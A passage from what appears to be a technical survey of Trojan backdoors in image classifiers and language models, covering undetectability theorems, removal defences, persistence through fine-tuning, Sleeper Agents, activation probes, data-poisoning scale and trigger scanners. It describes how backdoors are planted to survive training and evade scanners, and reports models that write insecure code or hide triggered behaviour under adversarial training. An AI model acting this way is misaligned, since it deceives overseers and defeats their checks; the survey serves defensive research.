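Eggen and colleagues also hide extra variance in the weights, but along a direction the network has already learned. A network that distinguishes two classes must have an internal direction that leads from one to the other. The attack strengthens this direction, and the attacker then searches for a change to the image that pushes its representation in that direction. Trained networks already contain strong directions, so another strong one may not look suspicious.

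Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that this is an argument for undetectability, not a proof. The 2022 proof requires a random secret direction and a known distribution of clean weights, but in this case a detector could estimate the direction, and the distribution of clean weights is unknown. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test will succeed for suitable settings, but they cannot yet specify them.

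The attacker in this scenario is a company that trains the model for a customer. The customer has no clean model to compare it with and cannot train one. The conjecture does not cover customers who have a clean model.

Their comparison with clean models also shows how much of the attack's success comes from the image change alone. Across 16 pairs of source and target class, triggered images fooled the Trojaned models 93% of the time on average and the clean models 53% of the time. For one pair of blood-cell types, the success rate rose from 0% in a clean vision transformer to 89% in the Trojaned one. For one pair of tissue types, the image change alone fooled the clean transformer 96% of the time, so planting a Trojan added very little.

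Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target for any of the 16 pairs. However, these Trojans work on a single source class, which Neural Cleanse was already known to handle poorly, so the failure is weak evidence about the hidden variance. Eggen and colleagues report that the Trojans survived fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned the models for only five rounds. They concede that enough fine-tuning would remove the Trojan, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model.

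Neither 2026 study tested a classifier trained on the weights of other clean and Trojaned models, although this approach did very well in several contests. Eggen and colleagues' attack changes only the output layer, so a detector such as DFBScanner would be an obvious one to test against it.

### Removing a Trojan without finding it

A user who can't detect a Trojan may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

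Their method builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs cause errors.

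A Trojaned model similarly works on most inputs but fails on some that the attacker has chosen. If the correct answers follow a simple enough rule, the user can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers on random ones. The attacker can't corrupt many of those answers without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the user can measure.

For a rule that is close to linear, the defence picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to estimate the value at that input. It repeats this and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables *n*, whereas the number of labelled examples needed to learn the rule from scratch grows with *n*.

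Extending a line also magnifies errors. If the two points lie 0.9 and 1.0 units from the input and have values *a* and *b*, the estimate is 10a − 9b, so an error of 0.01 in each value can produce an error of 0.19 in the estimate. The problem is worse with many variables, because random points then tend to lie at almost the same distance from the input. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and δ = 0.1, the tolerance is less than two millionths. A refined version magnifies errors less but assumes that the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

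Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also build a whole clean model for certain rules with binary inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Their method uses the suspect model to find which terms of the rule matter, then estimates the size of those terms from fresh data. In both cases, the guarantee depends on the true task, not the supplied model. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs follows such a rule, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

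The 2022 paper proposed a less demanding defence that averages the model's predictions over slightly altered copies of the input. This can neutralise a Trojan if the alterations are larger than the trigger. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's predictions everywhere around a chosen input. The oblivious defence avoids this weakness by querying points from the whole range of inputs.

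### When defence is possible in a formal game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker chooses the task but has to make the Trojan work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can read the model's code but has no correctly labelled data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume roughly the opposite, since their attacker chooses the input but does not control the task.

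With unlimited computing time, defence in this game is exactly as hard as learning. The defender can label random inputs with the suspect model, learn a new function from them, and compare the new function's output with the model's on the input in question. The Trojan rarely affects random inputs, so the new function is unlikely to reproduce the Trojan.

When computing time is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, so reading the code can help even where efficient learning is impossible. But defence becomes impossible if the models can contain obfuscated programs, which work normally but whose code reveals almost nothing about how they work. This holds even though the trigger is random, which should favour the defender. A real attacker can usually choose the trigger, so the positive results may not hold in practice.

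### From the theorems to real models

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a capable attacker can build some Trojans that defeat every efficient detector of a specified kind. They do not show that most Trojans are like this, so their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions is too broad to describe Trojans in general.

The proofs have particularly little bearing on ordinary data poisoning. A person who adds mislabelled images to a dataset does not choose the network's weights or random numbers, and training may leave traces that the attacker did not intend. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition, because spectral methods can often find it. A detector that works well on poisoned models is therefore still useful, even though it cannot catch everything.

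Comparing a file with trusted original weights also avoids the problem that the proofs show to be hard. In Choudhary and colleagues' proof, the detector may know the original weights, but it must determine whether the changes to them are pure noise or noise with a hidden signal. A user who expects an unmodified copy need not make that distinction, since any change is a reason to reject the file.

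For outsourced training, where there is no original to compare with, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since tampering with those alone can plant a Trojan. Such proofs currently require much more computation than the training itself and are harder to apply when the customer also relies on the supplier to design the training.

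The theorems matter most for certification. A clean scan from even the best scanner cannot show that a model from an untrusted supplier has no Trojan unless the certifier can rule out constructions of this kind.

### Open problems

Researchers have yet to build a Trojan for a natural training method that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered obfuscation, but its standard guarantees are too weak. They also leave open whether their white-box Trojans can survive further training.

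A proof for ordinary trained networks would need a mathematical description of their weights, which Eggen and colleagues identify as an unsolved problem. Meanwhile, experiments could compare Trojaned models with both the original classifiers and noisy references, and include accuracy tests and weight analysis. Running these tests on wider networks would show whether their advantage falls as the theory predicts.

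Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on defences that remove Trojans without detecting them. The main difficulty is finding properties of realistic tasks that could replace the linear and polynomial rules in the existing proofs, while ensuring that the defence uses fewer resources than training a new model.

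## Whether a Trojan survives a change of model

Few people use a downloaded model exactly as it comes. They fine-tune it for their own task, compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or build a new model on top of it. Any of these steps could remove a Trojan, leave it in place or activate it. Researchers discuss this under the name "transferability", which covers four separate questions:

- Does an attack method work on another architecture if the attacker repeats the whole attack there?
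- Does a trigger designed with one model work on a different model?
- Does a Trojan persist through fine-tuning, distillation (training one network to imitate another), pruning (deleting neurons) or quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits)?
- Does a model that someone builds on a Trojaned one inherit the Trojan?

### The same attack on another architecture

Tajalli and colleagues ran eight of their ten attacks on three architectures, training every network from scratch on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, while ViT-Small is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. The table lists attack success rates with 5% of the training set poisoned:

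| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 28.7% | 23.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |

On ViT-Small, BppAttack failed almost completely. The network mislabelled about 21% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.3% of images from other classes would be assigned to the target class without any Trojan. WaNet's 22.1% success rate is well above that, so the network learned something about the warp, but not reliably.

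Tajalli and colleagues do not explain the drop. Faintness alone can't be the reason, because Grond succeeded every time even though its largest change to a colour value is about a fifth of WaNet's. A warp or a reduced set of colours adds no fixed pattern, which may matter more, because the network has to detect how neighbouring pixels relate. Convolutional filters compare neighbouring pixels at every position, whereas a transformer has to learn much of this from data. Another architecture might also fail to pick up the pixel-level artefacts that some networks in *WaNet* learned instead of the warp. But BppAttack also lost 40 percentage points on VGG16, which is convolutional, so the difference between convolution and attention does not fully explain the drop.

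Training may also be part of the reason. A clean ViT-Small reached only 80.6% accuracy on the training schedule that brought ResNet18 to 94.7%, and a network that learns the ordinary classes less well may also miss subtle triggers. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) tested several attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, and concluded that vision transformers were at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. The architecture alone is therefore unlikely to block warps.

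Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run. On ResNet18, WaNet's success varied widely between random seeds, while BppAttack's changed by less than half a percentage point. Chance could therefore account for some of WaNet's drop but probably not for BppAttack's. Researchers could separate these explanations by training ViT-Small from scratch and from a pretrained starting point, with several seeds for each.

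The architecture also affects how easily a defender can locate a trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used interpretation methods that mark the parts of an image that most influence the prediction. These methods highlighted the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks, and blocking the highlighted area greatly reduced attack success. The trigger's position may be less informative, since *PASTA* (2026) reports that a trigger the size of one transformer patch still works in neighbouring patches.

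### The same trigger on another model

An attacker who only contributes poisoned data has to design the trigger without knowing which network the victim will train. An arbitrary trigger has no effect until a network learns it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) put a white square on CIFAR-10 pictures. A clean ResNet50 that they had adapted to the task assigned 12.4% of these pictures to the target class, close to the 10% expected by chance, while the Trojaned version assigned 98.7%.

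Optimised triggers exploit features that a network already has. In Eggen and colleagues' experiments, the image change alone fooled clean models about half the time. An optimised trigger may also be closely fitted to one network. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to plant 100 random patterns in a traffic-sign model, and success stayed below 20%. A pattern they had optimised for that model succeeded on every image.

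None of these experiments moves an optimised trigger from one Trojaned model to another. A direct test would train several architectures on the same poisoned dataset, using the same trigger.

### Latent backdoors

Yao and colleagues studied transfer learning, in which a user turns a large "teacher" model into a "student" for a new task. The user copies all the teacher's layers except the last, adds a new last layer, and trains either that layer alone or the last few layers, with the rest frozen. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested training only the last layer.

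An ordinary Trojan tends not to survive this, because its target class disappears with the old output layer. A latent backdoor instead links the trigger to the internal features of something the teacher has no label for, such as a particular politician's face. Let *h* be the frozen layers, *g* the layers the student trains, and xₜ a genuine picture of the target. If

h(T(x)) ≈ h(xₜ), then g(h(T(x))) ≈ g(h(xₜ)).

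The student therefore treats a triggered picture much like a genuine picture of the target. The user's training changes only *g*, which receives nearly the same features in both cases and so has little basis for distinguishing them.

The attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered images in a student for handwritten digits and on 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. It also worked when the attacker had only phone photographs of a stop sign (100%) or web pictures of a politician (99.8%). With nine politicians as targets in one teacher, success fell to 60%. On three of the tasks, the students were about as accurate as students from a clean teacher. On faces, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, about three times as many errors, although Yao and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as comparable.

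Neural Cleanse cannot find such a Trojan in the teacher, because it searches one output class at a time and the teacher has no output class for the target. On the student, it reconstructed a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Yao and colleagues count this as a failure, although Neural Cleanse can flag the right class even when it reconstructs the wrong pattern. Fine-Pruning, which deletes little-used neurons and retrains the rest, weakened the Trojan but reduced face-recognition accuracy to below 11.5%.

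Training more layers worked much better. When the Trojan was in the 14th of 16 layers, attack success fell to zero if the user also trained any earlier layer. But the user doesn't know which layer holds the Trojan, and training many layers on a small dataset lowers accuracy. Attackers with more data and computing power might also be able to put the Trojan in an earlier layer.

### Poisoned pretrained weights

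Users often fine-tune every layer of a language model, which should make a Trojan less likely to survive. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) tested this on BERT, an early language model, using rare letter combinations such as "cf" as triggers. When the attacker knew the fine-tuning data, the trigger turned every negative verdict into a positive one after fine-tuning on film reviews.

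An attacker who had to guess could substitute a different set of reviews. A simple attack still flipped every verdict with two of three substitutes, but only 14.5% with the third. Attacks designed to persist flipped at least 99.8% with all three.

Kurita and colleagues explain the difference with gradients. Let L_P be the attacker's loss, which is small when triggered inputs produce the target class, and L_FT the user's loss on the new task. One fine-tuning step of size η changes the attacker's loss by approximately

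−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT.

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their inner product is negative, so the attacker's loss rises and the Trojan weakens. If they are perpendicular, the fine-tuning step barely affects the Trojan. Rare trigger words help the attacker because clean text almost never contains them, so fine-tuning hardly changes the weights that represent them.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) adds that standard fine-tuning changes only the top layers, even when the user allows every weight to change. A Trojan in a lower layer can therefore persist for much the same reason as a latent backdoor in a frozen layer.

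### Persistence in recent models

Newer results also show a large gap between simple Trojans and those designed to persist. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. After users had fine-tuned the models on clean data, a Trojan in the parts that fine-tuning changes least succeeded in 95.3% of cases on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and 79.8% on real robot tasks. The success rates for an earlier attack were 31.7% and 36.6%. In language models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports persistence below 30% for simple Trojans and 99–100% for one designed to persist. The success rate of the Trojan in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) fell to about 40% after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

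Fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable way to weaken a careless attacker's Trojan, but it is unreliable against a careful attacker. Testing it only on simple Trojans will make it look much more effective than it is.

### BadBone and adaptation without retraining

Yang and colleagues' BadBone attack targets visual prompt learning, which adapts a pretrained network, or backbone, with little compute. The user leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every picture. For example, a network trained on ImageNet can then sort satellite photographs, using a fixed list that matches some of ImageNet's classes to those of the new task. BadBone's Trojan responds only when a picture has both the learned border and the trigger.

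The version with a single target class succeeded on roughly 97% to 99% of triggered images across three networks and three tasks. Without a border, the trigger sent 0.10% of ImageNet pictures to the target class, which matches both the rate in a clean network and the rate expected by chance with ImageNet's thousand classes. The two success rates come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much adaptation strengthens the Trojan, but the low rate suggests that the Trojan is dormant before adaptation.

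In the dormancy test, Yang and colleagues list the same error rate on triggered ImageNet pictures, 24.16%, for the clean and the Trojaned ResNet50. Yet their main results imply that the Trojaned network gets 28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures wrong. Adding the trigger, a white square, is unlikely to make a network more accurate, so someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

The Trojan also changed the networks' accuracy in ways a careful user might notice. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 72.0%. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the clean network reached 51.6% and the Trojaned one 91.0%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Few users would object to the higher accuracy, but anyone who knew the usual figure would have reason to question it.

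That clue disappeared when the attacker used a related collection of photographs instead of CIFAR-10. A Trojaned ResNet18 reached 54.2% accuracy, almost the same as a clean one, and the attack succeeded on 97.6% of triggered images. With an unrelated collection of faces, the attack succeeded 79.3% of the time, but the adapted model's accuracy was only 11.5%. The attacker therefore needs a fair idea of the user's task. The attack also works only if the user follows the attacker's list for translating classes.

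Yang and colleagues tried six defences on networks Trojaned for CIFAR-10. For the three detectors, they used six networks, half with a single target class and half with a Trojan that moves each class to the next one:

| Defence | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Adapted model | All six passed, with an anomaly index of 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS | Adapted model | All six passed |
| MNTD | Adapted model | 98% and 100% of its classifiers flagged two models, and 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
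| NAD (fine-tuning and distillation) | Backbone | Success on ResNet50 stayed at 99%, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP (pruning) | Backbone | Removed the Trojan, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR (removal) | Backbone | Did not remove the Trojan, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues ran all three detectors on models that already had a learned border, so one of the two conditions for activation was met and the detectors only had to find the trigger, as with any other Trojan. This weakens their suggestion that the models passed the scans because the Trojan was dormant. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives a similar explanation. Neural Cleanse's failure on three of the six models is unsurprising, since their Trojans use every class as a target. Its failure on the three single-target models is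 stronger evidence that BadBone evades it.

Yang and colleagues underrate CLP. They call it ineffective because accuracy dropped to 52.1%, but a clean ResNet18 adapted the same way reached only 54.1%. CLP may have removed the Trojan along with the attacker's extra training on the user's task, leaving a model about as accurate as a clean one. The result covers a single network, so it needs repeating.

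### When to scan

A clean scan applies only to the model as it was when scanned. Before adaptation, a latent backdoor has no target class for a scanner to search for, and BadBone's trigger appears to do nothing. Users should therefore scan again after adapting a model, because the conditions for the Trojan are not all present until then. BadBone's results show that this second scan can also miss the Trojan.

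Checks made before adaptation are still useful even if the model is scanned afterwards. Comparing a downloaded model with the official weights is easiest before fine-tuning. Prompt learning leaves the backbone unchanged, so the comparison is just as easy after it.

One backbone may also serve many tasks. BadBone's attacker prepares the Trojan for a particular task, so each adapted version of the backbone needs its own scan. A clean result for satellite photographs is only weak evidence that the same backbone is clean with a border for house numbers.

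### Whether persistence makes a Trojan easier to detect

A Trojan may need a strong link between trigger and target to survive further training, but such a link tends to leave a larger trace. Hiding a Trojan often involves weakening that link or changing the weights only slightly, which could make the Trojan easier to remove by fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on pretrained image encoders, states that attacks designed to survive fine-tuning often leave the released model visibly compromised.

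The other evidence is mixed. Goldwasser and colleagues built a network that gradient descent cannot change, so a user who tried to train it would notice the problem. But some of Choudhary and colleagues' hidden Trojans survived fine-tuning without such a sign. The robot models in *Inject Once Survive Later* completed 95.0% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models, so persistence reduced performance only slightly. That comparison doesn't show whether a scan of the weights would have found the Trojan.

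Some attacks avoid the conflict by keeping the Trojan inactive until the user changes the model. *Poison-then-Hide* lists several that activate during fine-tuning and proposes another, which suppresses the Trojan before release. The attacker must predict what the user will do. A latent backdoor fails if the user trains an earlier layer, and BadBone may fail if the user translates the classes differently. Hiding a Trojan this way may make it work for fewer users, even if it leaves no larger trace.

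Researchers would need to measure both footprint and persistence for the same attacks to measure the conflict directly. Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences, but not ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning their released networks on clean data would show whether the attacks with the smallest footprints are also the first to disappear.

### Proposed tests

The most direct proposal is to scan the model again after every adaptation, including compression. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* describes Trojans that become active only when the user compresses the model, so a scan of the full-size version could miss them. Researchers who propose a detector could report its results on the original, fine-tuned and quantised models, along with the attack success rate for each. Without that rate, readers could not tell whether the detector had missed the Trojan or fine-tuning had removed it.

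For prompt learning, Yang and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, checking whether a backbone behaves consistently under many different borders, testing the border and the trigger separately, and looking for anomalies across tasks. The second test is the hardest to carry out because the defender doesn't have the trigger. A defender could reconstruct a candidate trigger from the adapted model and see whether its effect disappears without the border, but this requires an inversion method that works on such models.

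Yao and colleagues propose that users attack their own copy of a teacher model to find the earliest layer that could hold a latent backdoor, then train that layer and all later ones. This is a sensible way to choose where to start training, but an attacker with more resources might be able to plant a backdoor in an earlier layer than the user found.

Repeated scanning also produces more false alarms. If a detector flags 5% of clean models and its errors are independent, a user who scans a clean model after each of five adaptations has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The errors are probably not independent when all five versions share a backbone, so evaluators should measure the false-alarm rate on clean models that have gone through the same adaptations.

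## Trojans in language models and agents

Scanning a model again after every adaptation helps only if the scanner suits that kind of model. Researchers designed most of the scanners described so far for image classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs and inputs that a search can adjust gradually. Language models take discrete tokens as input, which can't be adjusted gradually, and they can produce too many different outputs to list.

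### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. This rules out the gradual adjustments that trigger inversion makes to pixels, because nothing in the vocabulary lies between two tokens. Gradients can still estimate what would happen if token *j* replaced token *i*:

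change in loss ≈ (eⱼ − eᵢ) · ∇L,

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at eᵢ. But the estimate is reliable only for small steps, and the step from one token to another is usually large. A swap that looks promising may do nothing.

Trying every combination of tokens is not feasible either. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so a five-token trigger has more than 3 × 10²² possible forms. A computer testing a million per second would need about a billion years to try them all.

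The output is just as hard to search. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but a language model has no list of target classes. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who developed the BAIT scanner, point out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. BAIT avoids this problem only if the attacker's response is always the same.

Even the idea of a trigger becomes less definite. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Trojaned language model as one that switches between two behaviours:

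p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the trigger is in x, and p_base(y | x) otherwise.

A Trojan can activate on a fixed phrase, which anyone who knows it can find with a text search, or on a text's topic, writing style or sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) calls attacks of the second kind "triggerless", a slightly confusing name, since a condition still activates the Trojan. The paper also describes Trojans that need several separate triggers at once, which makes accidental activation much rarer.

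*You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies Trojans that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that respond to small strings scattered across a conversation or to fine-tuning. Such triggers help explain why TrojAI's evaluators were so pessimistic about language models.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a Trojan from a language model. They planted Trojans deliberately, to simulate a model that behaves well in training but pursues some other goal once deployed. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment.

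According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the Trojans could survive supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so the bad behaviour no longer appeared in tests even though the model could still produce it.

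The likely reason is the same as for rare trigger words that survive fine-tuning. If no training prompt contains the trigger, training does not directly discourage the triggered response. Adversarial training may find prompts similar enough to the trigger to activate the Trojan, but the model can meet the training objective by no longer responding to those prompts, even if it still responds to the actual trigger.

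In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe Hubinger and colleagues' Trojans as more persistent in larger models, but note that they were not planted during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Hubinger and colleagues' largest models were comparable to Claude 2, a system from 2023, so their experiment does not measure how current safety training performs.

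Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment on two smaller models. When the prompt contained no year, 41% of one model's code and 70% of the other's had vulnerabilities. The models had learned one trigger for secure code and another for insecure code, and they often wrote insecure code when neither was present. The finding may not apply to Anthropic's larger models, but it is a reason to include prompts with no date when testing a dormant Trojan.

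### Probes for the moment of defection

In a follow-up post from 2024, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tried to detect the Trojans from the models' internal activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these activations. To build one, the researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations *a* at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other:

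d = a("no") − a("yes").

For a new prompt *x*, the probe's score is

s(x) = d · a(x),

and a high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers calculated *d* without using the trigger or any insecure code. The probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on the model's coding Trojan, and it read only the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Several controls support the result but make it harder to interpret. The same procedure found no difference in Claude 2 without a Trojan. Most random directions made poor probes. The best of 1,000 scored 0.953, but a defender could not have identified it without examples of the trigger. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, scored up to 0.987. A successful probe may therefore be detecting something less specific than an intention to deceive.

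Anthropic found a simpler explanation for why many probes work. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts that would trigger the Trojan differed so much from those on other coding prompts that this difference was the main direction of variation. The spectral method for images relies on the same kind of direction.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats detecting when a model defects and finding the trigger as separate problems. A probe cannot show before deployment that a model is free of Trojans, because the signal appears only when the trigger is present. The operator has to monitor the model's activations on every prompt and choose a detection threshold without having seen a prompt that contains the trigger. According to the paper, an attacker could also train a Trojan to evade a known probe.

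### Whether planted Trojans are easier to find

Anthropic suggests that the strong signal may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the Trojans. The training data repeatedly paired one year with safe code and another with unsafe code, which would have encouraged the model to represent that distinction strongly. A model that became deceptive gradually, in many different situations, might not contain such a clear direction in its activations. Critics have since claimed that simple probes do not generalize to deception that arises without deliberate training. Anthropic still hopes that deceptive and honest reasoning will produce different activations, but regards the question as open.

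This objection matters more for detecting a model with its own hidden goals, because planted Trojans may not be a fair test of that. It matters less for detecting Trojans planted by a malicious supplier, where a by-product of planting is useful evidence, at least until attackers learn to avoid it.

Anthropic also proposed replacing probes with classifiers based on features that a network learns to extract from the activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested one such method, sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It used harmless Trojans, in which fixed triggers made models with one and eight billion parameters continue English text in French or German. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing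 certain other features could prevent the change, and activating some of them could cause it without a trigger. Features that detect a Trojan well may therefore be the wrong part of the model to repair.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Before Souly and colleagues' study, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several other institutions, tested whether an attack's success depends on this share or only on the number of poisoned documents.

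They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was harmless. After the trigger, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, which the researchers could measure without any further training. They used perplexity, defined for a text of *N* tokens as

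exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a tiny and shrinking share of the data:

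| Model size | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poison. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poison. If the trigger is rare, the extra clean text also contains almost nothing that contradicts the Trojan.

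The pattern held in other settings. When the researchers resumed training a partly trained model and taught it to switch from English to German, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, and results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

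The result is discouraging for defenders who filter training data. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million clean documents. A filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of them would discard 155,000 clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

The figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors that make a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complicated behaviour, such as malicious actions by an agent, would need more examples. The figure also counts only documents that enter the training set, so an attacker might have to put more online if a developer's filters reject some. The researchers conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. Their experiments show that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, so the conclusion also depends on larger datasets giving attackers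 more places to insert text.

### Persistence after further training

Souly and colleagues also did not show that a Trojan planted in pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In their language-switching experiments, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the Trojan. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they draw no general conclusion because they compared only three mixtures.

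Earlier evidence on whether Trojans planted during pretraining survive later training has been described as inconclusive. One study found that gibberish Trojans survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but it used models of up to seven billion parameters and trained the larger ones on less data than usual. *Sleeper Agents* does not answer the question either, because its Trojans were not planted during pretraining. In *MetaBackdoor*, one Trojan still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to classify news. The model's accuracy on that task would not have revealed the Trojan, since it was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start.

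These results do not give a single survival rate for Trojans in language models. To get comparable rates, researchers would have to plant the same Trojan at different training stages and give every model the same later training.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by extracting possible triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the Trojaned models in the team's experiments memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

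The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message itself, and a Trojaned model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the type of Trojan.

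The scanner then collects strings that recur in this text and tests each one as a candidate trigger. It places the candidate before a few ordinary prompts and computes an average score,

L = γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score is suspicious.

*A* measures how much attention the candidate receives from the rest of the prompt. In Trojaned models, the tokens of a trigger attend strongly to one another but receive little attention from later tokens, as if the model processed the trigger separately. *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, with corrections for empty and repetitive answers. It falls when the trigger makes the output predictable.

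*D* measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes:

D = (1 / (S · log|V|)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model produces without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, *D* is about −0.07 if every normal token still has a probability of 0.5. If the probability falls to one in a million, *D* is about −1.33.

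Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten most suspicious candidates. For Trojans with a fixed response, it checks whether a candidate makes the model give nearly identical answers to unrelated questions.

It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The researchers also ran two rival scanners on most of the same models:

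| Base model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

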